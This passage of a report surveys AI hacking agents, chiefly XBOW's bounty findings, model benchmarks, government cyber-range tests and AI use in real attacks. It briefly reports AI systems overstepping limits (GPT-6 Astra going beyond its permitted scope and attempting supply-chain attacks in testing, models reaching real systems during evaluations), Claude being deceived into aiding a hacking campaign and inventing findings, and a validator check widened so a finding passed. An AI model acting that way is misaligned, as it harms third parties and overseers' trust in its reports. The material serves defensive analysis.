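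Others objected to ranking a company against individuals. HackerOne agreed and split its rankings for this reason. Its co-founder Michiel Prins pointed out that XBOW had venture funding and several people behind it, but added that many human hackers also use AI. Waisman wrote that the leaderboard had never been XBOW's goal, and in August 2025 the company stopped competing for rank to focus on testing customers' software before release. It kept using HackerOne to try experimental features.

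The most substantial criticism concerned the kind of flaws XBOW found. Casey Ellis, founder of the rival bounty platform Bugcrowd, said agents like XBOW's do best on flaws that are easy to test for and easy for a program to confirm. Prins said XBOW excelled in volume but not yet in "business impact". CyberScoop put XBOW's score at around 17, apparently on HackerOne's impact scale of 1 to 50. De Moor disagreed and promised to publish more complex examples.

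The Redmine flaw shows that the agent could sometimes go further, but Prins was right that loopholes in an application's own rules are hard for AI to find. They were still hard to find in October 2026, when *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested six AI systems on 132 real flaws in business logic. The systems found 41 of the flaws at least once without source code and 58 with it. All six missed 69 flaws with or without the code. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.2, but stronger ones were available by then, so these figures probably understate what the best systems could do.

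XBOW also earned less in bounties than it spent running the agent, De Moor conceded, though many payments were still outstanding and he expected computing to get cheaper. XBOW was using HackerOne mainly to test the agent and to collect records of its work for improving its models, rather than to make a profit. Given the loss, its first place was not evidence that an AI could hunt bugs profitably in 2025.

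### Bounty programs after XBOW

Bounty programs now deal with many more people using AI. In *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*, Abdullahi argues that AI makes it easier to start hunting for bugs, but that simple findings may swamp the staff who read the reports. He says this partly explains why the average researcher earned less even as Microsoft paid out a record total. He advises companies to pay for deep design flaws instead of surface ones that automated tools can find.

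Some programs have changed what they reward. According to Microsoft's *We value your research*, the company's leaderboards have ranked researchers by bounty earnings instead of points since July 2026. That makes it harder to climb by submitting many low-value reports. Google cut its rewards for Chrome flaws in May 2026 and raised some of them in October. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the basic reward for a memory corruption flaw quadrupled to $2,000 and that high-impact flaws could now earn up to $20,000.

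### Microsoft and Chrome in 2026

XBOW's best evidence against the criticism that it finds only minor flaws came in spring 2026. *Three Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Software Identified Autonomously by XBOW* (Waisman, 2026) announced three flaws that let an outsider run code on Microsoft's servers. Two were in Bing's image search and one was in a pricing system for Microsoft devices. Microsoft gave each a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Its advisory for one of the Bing flaws, reproduced in the GCVE vulnerability database, credits XBOW and records no known attacks.

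XBOW's *A Shell Is Worth a Thousand Images* describes how the agent found the Bing flaws. Bing lets people search with a picture and, by design, fetches the picture from a web address they provide. The agent noticed an odd error after some of these fetches. It ran dozens of small experiments to rule out explanations and work out which program was handling the files. It found that a specially written image file could make Bing's image converter run commands with full administrator rights. XBOW used only harmless, read-only commands to prove this.

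The validator almost rejected the finding because it checked for the output of a Linux command, and some of the Bing servers ran Windows. XBOW says no human was in the loop, but it also writes that "the investigation widened" the check to accept Windows output, so it is unclear whether the agent or a member of staff made the change. XBOW acknowledges that this kind of flaw was old and that similar attacks on image converters were public a decade ago, but its researchers were impressed by the agent's persistence with a lead that most testers would have dropped.

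XBOW says the three flaws put it in the top ten of Microsoft's bug bounty leaderboard, as the first and only AI there. This was presumably the list for the first quarter of 2026, which Microsoft published in *Congratulations to the top MSRC 2026 Q1 security researchers!* (2026). "Only AI" probably means the only entrant that presents itself as an AI, because a leaderboard doesn't show which human researchers used AI.

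XBOW's $250,000 reward for an attack on Chrome, announced in October 2026, was a different sort of achievement because people worked with the AI throughout. Google offers this reward for a full chain, a series of exploits that starts with a web page and ends with the attacker's program running outside Chrome's protective sandbox. XBOW's chain was the first to win it under rules that Google introduced in April 2026. Dolan-Gavitt's *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (2026) describes the three flaws it used. One in Chrome's JavaScript engine gave the attacker control of the memory set aside for a page's scripts, one in the handling of animated images let the attacker change memory outside that area, and one in the crash reporter let the attacker escape the sandbox. The victim only had to load a page. Google reproduced the attack and fixed the flaws, according to XBOW's press release, published in Chinese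 by 蕃新聞 as *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026).

The work took six days in August and cost about $40,000 in usage of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months. XBOW's own first submission had taken two months. The reward was about six times the cost of the model, not counting salaries or the earlier attempt.

XBOW's accounts differ on how many people took part. XBOW (2026) credits "a single human researcher collaborating with AI agents", while Dolan-Gavitt writes of "researchers" who chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' results and decided which flaws to combine. He calculated the cost from the logs of Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, so at least part of the work ran on it. The reward is therefore good evidence of what skilled researchers can do with a strong model, but we can learn little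 from it about the product XBOW sells, which tests web applications rather than browsers.

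## XBOW beside newer models and other AI hacking systems

### GPT-5 and the value of the harness

An AI hacking agent's performance depends on both its language model and the software around the model, called a harness. The harness gives the model tools, limits how the model uses them and checks the results.

XBOW made its main case for the harness in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 had appeared no better at hacking exercises than the older o3, and unable to complete any of the simulated network attacks without help. But De Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that when GPT-5 replaced the alloy of Sonnet and Gemini in XBOW's agent, the agent's pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. The median successful exploit took 17 rounds instead of 24. On live HackerOne targets,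 the agent broke into nearly twice as many sites in the same time.

They also checked how many of each other's vulnerabilities the two versions could find. In a single run, the GPT-5 agent found 70% of those the alloy had found, while the alloy found 23% of those GPT-5 had found.

De Moor and Ziegler kept the harness and changed the model, so the gain of 24 percentage points measures what the new model contributed. They credit XBOW's platform with bringing out GPT-5's ability, but testing that would require running GPT-5 on the same applications with and without the harness. OpenAI's results can't serve as the run without it because OpenAI used different exercises.

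The harness still seems to have mattered. XBOW had gained little from o3, which scored level with GPT-5 in OpenAI's tests, so XBOW's agent probably drew on GPT-5 abilities that those tests missed. De Moor and Ziegler mention GPT-5's skill at writing long, correct sequences of commands. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GPT-5 sometimes identified the right path and then failed to follow it. A harness can compensate for this kind of unreliability by making many fresh attempts.

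Evidence from outside XBOW is mixed. In the Codex experiment on XBOW's 104 public exercises, a newer model raised the score more than specialised software did. HackerOne gave three leading models the same prompt and tools and asked them to judge from source code whether reported flaws were exploitable. The best and worst differed by one verdict in 38. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) points to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model matched the leaders when given more scaffolding (another word for a harness). A penetration tester argues in *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* that such results from the security company AISLE did not hold up when others tested the models under similar conditions.

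The case for a harness that checks the model's work is stronger. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) quotes the network equipment maker Cisco, which found frontier models' vulnerability claims wrong so often that unreviewed output was "worthless". Telling the models to be more careful did not help much. Cisco got better results when it made the models state their claims in a form they could check, and then check them.

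### XBOW's tests of GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview and Grok 4.5

XBOW tests new models on old versions of open-source applications where it once found a real vulnerability. The agent gets 80 actions and passes only if it proves the flaw with a working exploit.

| Model | Published | Result on XBOW's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Missed 10% of flaws, against 18% for Opus 4.6 and 40% for GPT-5 |
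| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Missed 42% fewer than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both had source code |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | Found about 93%, slightly more than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the tested range |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview seem to have performed about equally. If Opus 4.6 again missed 18%, a 42% reduction means Mythos Preview missed about 10%, the same as GPT-5.5. *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* (Ford, 2026) announced that GPT-5.5 was now part of the product and had cut misses by 75% compared with GPT-5 and 44% compared with Opus 4.6. These percentages restate the April figures and do not come from a second test.

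Comparisons between years are less reliable. GPT-5 missed 21% of the flaws in August 2025 but 40% in the April 2026 comparison, so XBOW must have changed the benchmark or the scoring in between. Ziegler called GPT-5.5 a "step change". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, quoted by MindFort, saw only "a marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex, which is newer than GPT-5.

For Mythos Preview, Ziegler recommends looking at the odds of discovery, which are the hits divided by the misses. Odds of 11 mean a hit rate of 11/12, or about 92%, and odds of 7.5 mean a hit rate of about 88%. The model with the lower odds misses about 12 flaws in 100 instead of 8, and customers worry about missed flaws. Odds show this difference more clearly than hit rates do, but they also make small gains look dramatic when the hit rate is already high.

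The ranking also depends on what XBOW holds constant. Mythos Preview was far ahead of its rivals when the models wrote the same amount of text, but its lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller when they took the same number of actions. Other models matched or beat it at the same estimated cost, because Anthropic planned to charge five times the price of an Opus model. Two months later, XBOW found that Grok 4.5 solved roughly 75% of the cases for about $1, against 65% for the nearest alternatives. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Grok only on much larger budgets.

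Mythos Preview was best at reading source code, yet taking away the live site hurt its results more than taking away the code. Ziegler finds this notable because every flaw in the benchmark was visible in the code. The scoring may explain part of this, since producing a working exploit without being able to test and correct it is much harder than pointing to the faulty line. XBOW sells safe access to live sites, so it has an interest in showing that such access is valuable.

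A more basic limit is that the benchmark contains only flaws XBOW has already found. A score of 93% means the agent rediscovered 93% of those flaws. It doesn't measure how many flaws in the same applications XBOW has never found. Scores are also close to the maximum, and Ziegler wrote that GPT-5.5 with source code had effectively ended the test's usefulness. Scores on old flaws can also overstate a model's ability. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public test called ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

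### Other systems that look for flaws

Most of the best-known AI vulnerability finders read source code, often from software that thousands of organisations use, while XBOW attacks one customer's running site.

| System | Target | Access | Proof of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW | A customer's web application | Running site, source code optional | Working exploit, checked by code or AI agents |
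| Google's Big Sleep | Widely used software | Source code | Input that triggers the flaw, then expert review |
| AI Cyber Challenge finalists | Open-source programs with planted flaws | Source code | Input that triggers the flaw |
| Project Glasswing | Participants' own and open-source software | Source code | Up to each participant |
| Horizon3's NodeZero | A customer's networks and systems | Running systems | Successful attack |

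Google's DeepMind and its Project Zero security team built Big Sleep, which found a memory flaw in the SQLite database in 2024 before the faulty code reached an official release. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, where finalists' systems had to both find and repair flaws without human help. *AI Pentesting Agents* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that these systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted. XBOW advises on repairs, but the customer's engineers have to write them.

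Project Glasswing gives defenders access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview before everyone else. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that around 40 organisations had access, including the 12 members of Glasswing. Ganglani credits the model with finding a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Fort, of AISLE, says his company's system has found more zero-days in code that Mythos had already searched. He is promoting a competing product, but his claim is easier to check than most because there are public CVEs.

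Among XBOW's commercial rivals, Horizon3 covers the networks that XBOW leaves out, and investors value it at $2 billion. *Cobalt launches autonomous pentest for continuous testing* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a service that can return findings within 24 hours, with experienced testers reviewing the plan and enforcing the scope of every engagement. SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting* (2026) reports that Bugcrowd now sells agentic pentesting too. Bugcrowd's founder had previously said that agents do best on flaws that are easy to test for.

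### The AI Security Institute's network attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell, tests models by having them attack cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. An attacker on a range usually has to break into one machine, steal passwords and move on to other machines, so the tests cover much more than web flaws.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a weakly defended 32-step range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, as did GPT-5.5, and a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The AI Security Institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. On 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*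 (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model XBOW used against Chrome, never solved it.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version. A real company might have noticed the attack, though many have nobody watching their networks at night.

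Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also points to a sharp improvement. On tests of finding zero-days in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category.

Gains this large from one model to the next suggest that XBOW's harness will matter less for finding a way in, though it may matter more for keeping the agent under control. Mythos Preview correctly judged whether borderline scripts were safe to run only 77.8% of the time, less often than the older Opus 4.6, because it tended to apply the rules literally rather than follow their intent. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent testers caught GPT-6 Astra going beyond its permitted scope. Martin (2026) says in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more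 than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026.

A company that tests its live online shop with such a model needs to keep the model out of its suppliers' networks, so XBOW's guardian checks each action. Ciccone (2026), in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?*, adds that XBOW monitors the customer's site and backs off if the site slows down.

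### Attack and defence

Defenders have some advantages. They can test software before release, give the agent their source code, log in under every role without hiding, and repeat a test after each repair. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that AI lets people find and fix vulnerabilities "faster than ever". The Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

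Attackers need only one flaw, as Ciccone points out, and they don't have to avoid damage or write a report. They can also manage with a weaker model, because an attacker who can try thousands of sites cheaply can fail at most of them and still break into some. XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* estimates that GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, was about half a year behind Mythos Preview.

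A rough calculation shows how these advantages compare. Suppose an application has ten flaws and the owner's AI tester has a 90% chance of finding each one, which is GPT-5.5's rate on XBOW's benchmark. If the chances are independent, the tester finds all ten only 35% of the time (0.9^10). An attacker whose model is half as good, at 45% per flaw, has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one in the untested application (1 − 0.55^10). If the owner tests first and repairs everything found, a given flaw helps the attacker only if the owner missed it and the attacker finds it, which has a 4.5% chance (0.1 × 0.45). The attacker's chance of finding at least one then falls to about 37% (1 − 0.955^10).

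Testing helps a lot, but even a much weaker attacker has a fair chance of success. The true chance may be lower because similar models tend to miss the same flaws. It rises quickly if the owner is slow to make repairs, and XBOW's backlog of unreported Docker Hub flaws shows that finding flaws often takes less time than dealing with them.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI favours attackers for now. According to Martin, Chismon argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely. An attacker can let an agent change settings on a stranger's server and see what happens, but a bank that did this to its own payment system could cause the outage it was trying to prevent.

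XBOW nevertheless supports wide access to strong models, which suits a company that depends on other companies' models. It approved when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, and compared restricted access to the "private club" of invited insiders who shared news of vulnerabilities around 2000. The White House, by contrast, urged Anthropic not to give Mythos Preview to more organisations, according to Axios. Criminals can't download XBOW's own agent, but other agents are now available to them.

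### AI in real attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers had tricked Claude by posing as a security firm carrying out authorised tests. XBOW tries to prevent this kind of deception by asking for proof of ownership. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords, so the attackers had to check its work for false positives, as legitimate testers do.

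By 2026 criminals were using agents too. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who built a framework from a coding chatbot and written instructions, then stole thousands of credentials in under six hours.

ARTEX, an AI penetration testing framework, was the tool that worried officials most that autumn. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that a state-backed group used it to speed up an attack through ConnectWise, whose software IT firms use to manage their customers' computers. In October, a criminal group began using ARTEX against financial companies, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). By late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) had named six groups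 that used it.

ARTEX works in rounds, much as XBOW's solvers do. Justin Elze writes in TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* that the individual tools are familiar, but an agent can now follow up every odd response with little effort. Companies have many old or obscure applications that nobody thought worth hours of an attacker's time, and Elze expects them to suffer. He also notes that such attacks are noisy. In one case they left hundreds of logged events, which gives a company that reads its logs a chance to intervene.

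Officials grew more worried during the autumn. In September, Martin reported record numbers of patches but no comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reported that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks increase markedly since September. Attacks overall may not have increased, since some attackers may have changed their tools. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new, and said attacks cost little because attackers could combine hacking frameworks with cheap open models or with access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. OpenAI's safeguards do not stop an attacker who runs an open model. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), to install patches within hours.
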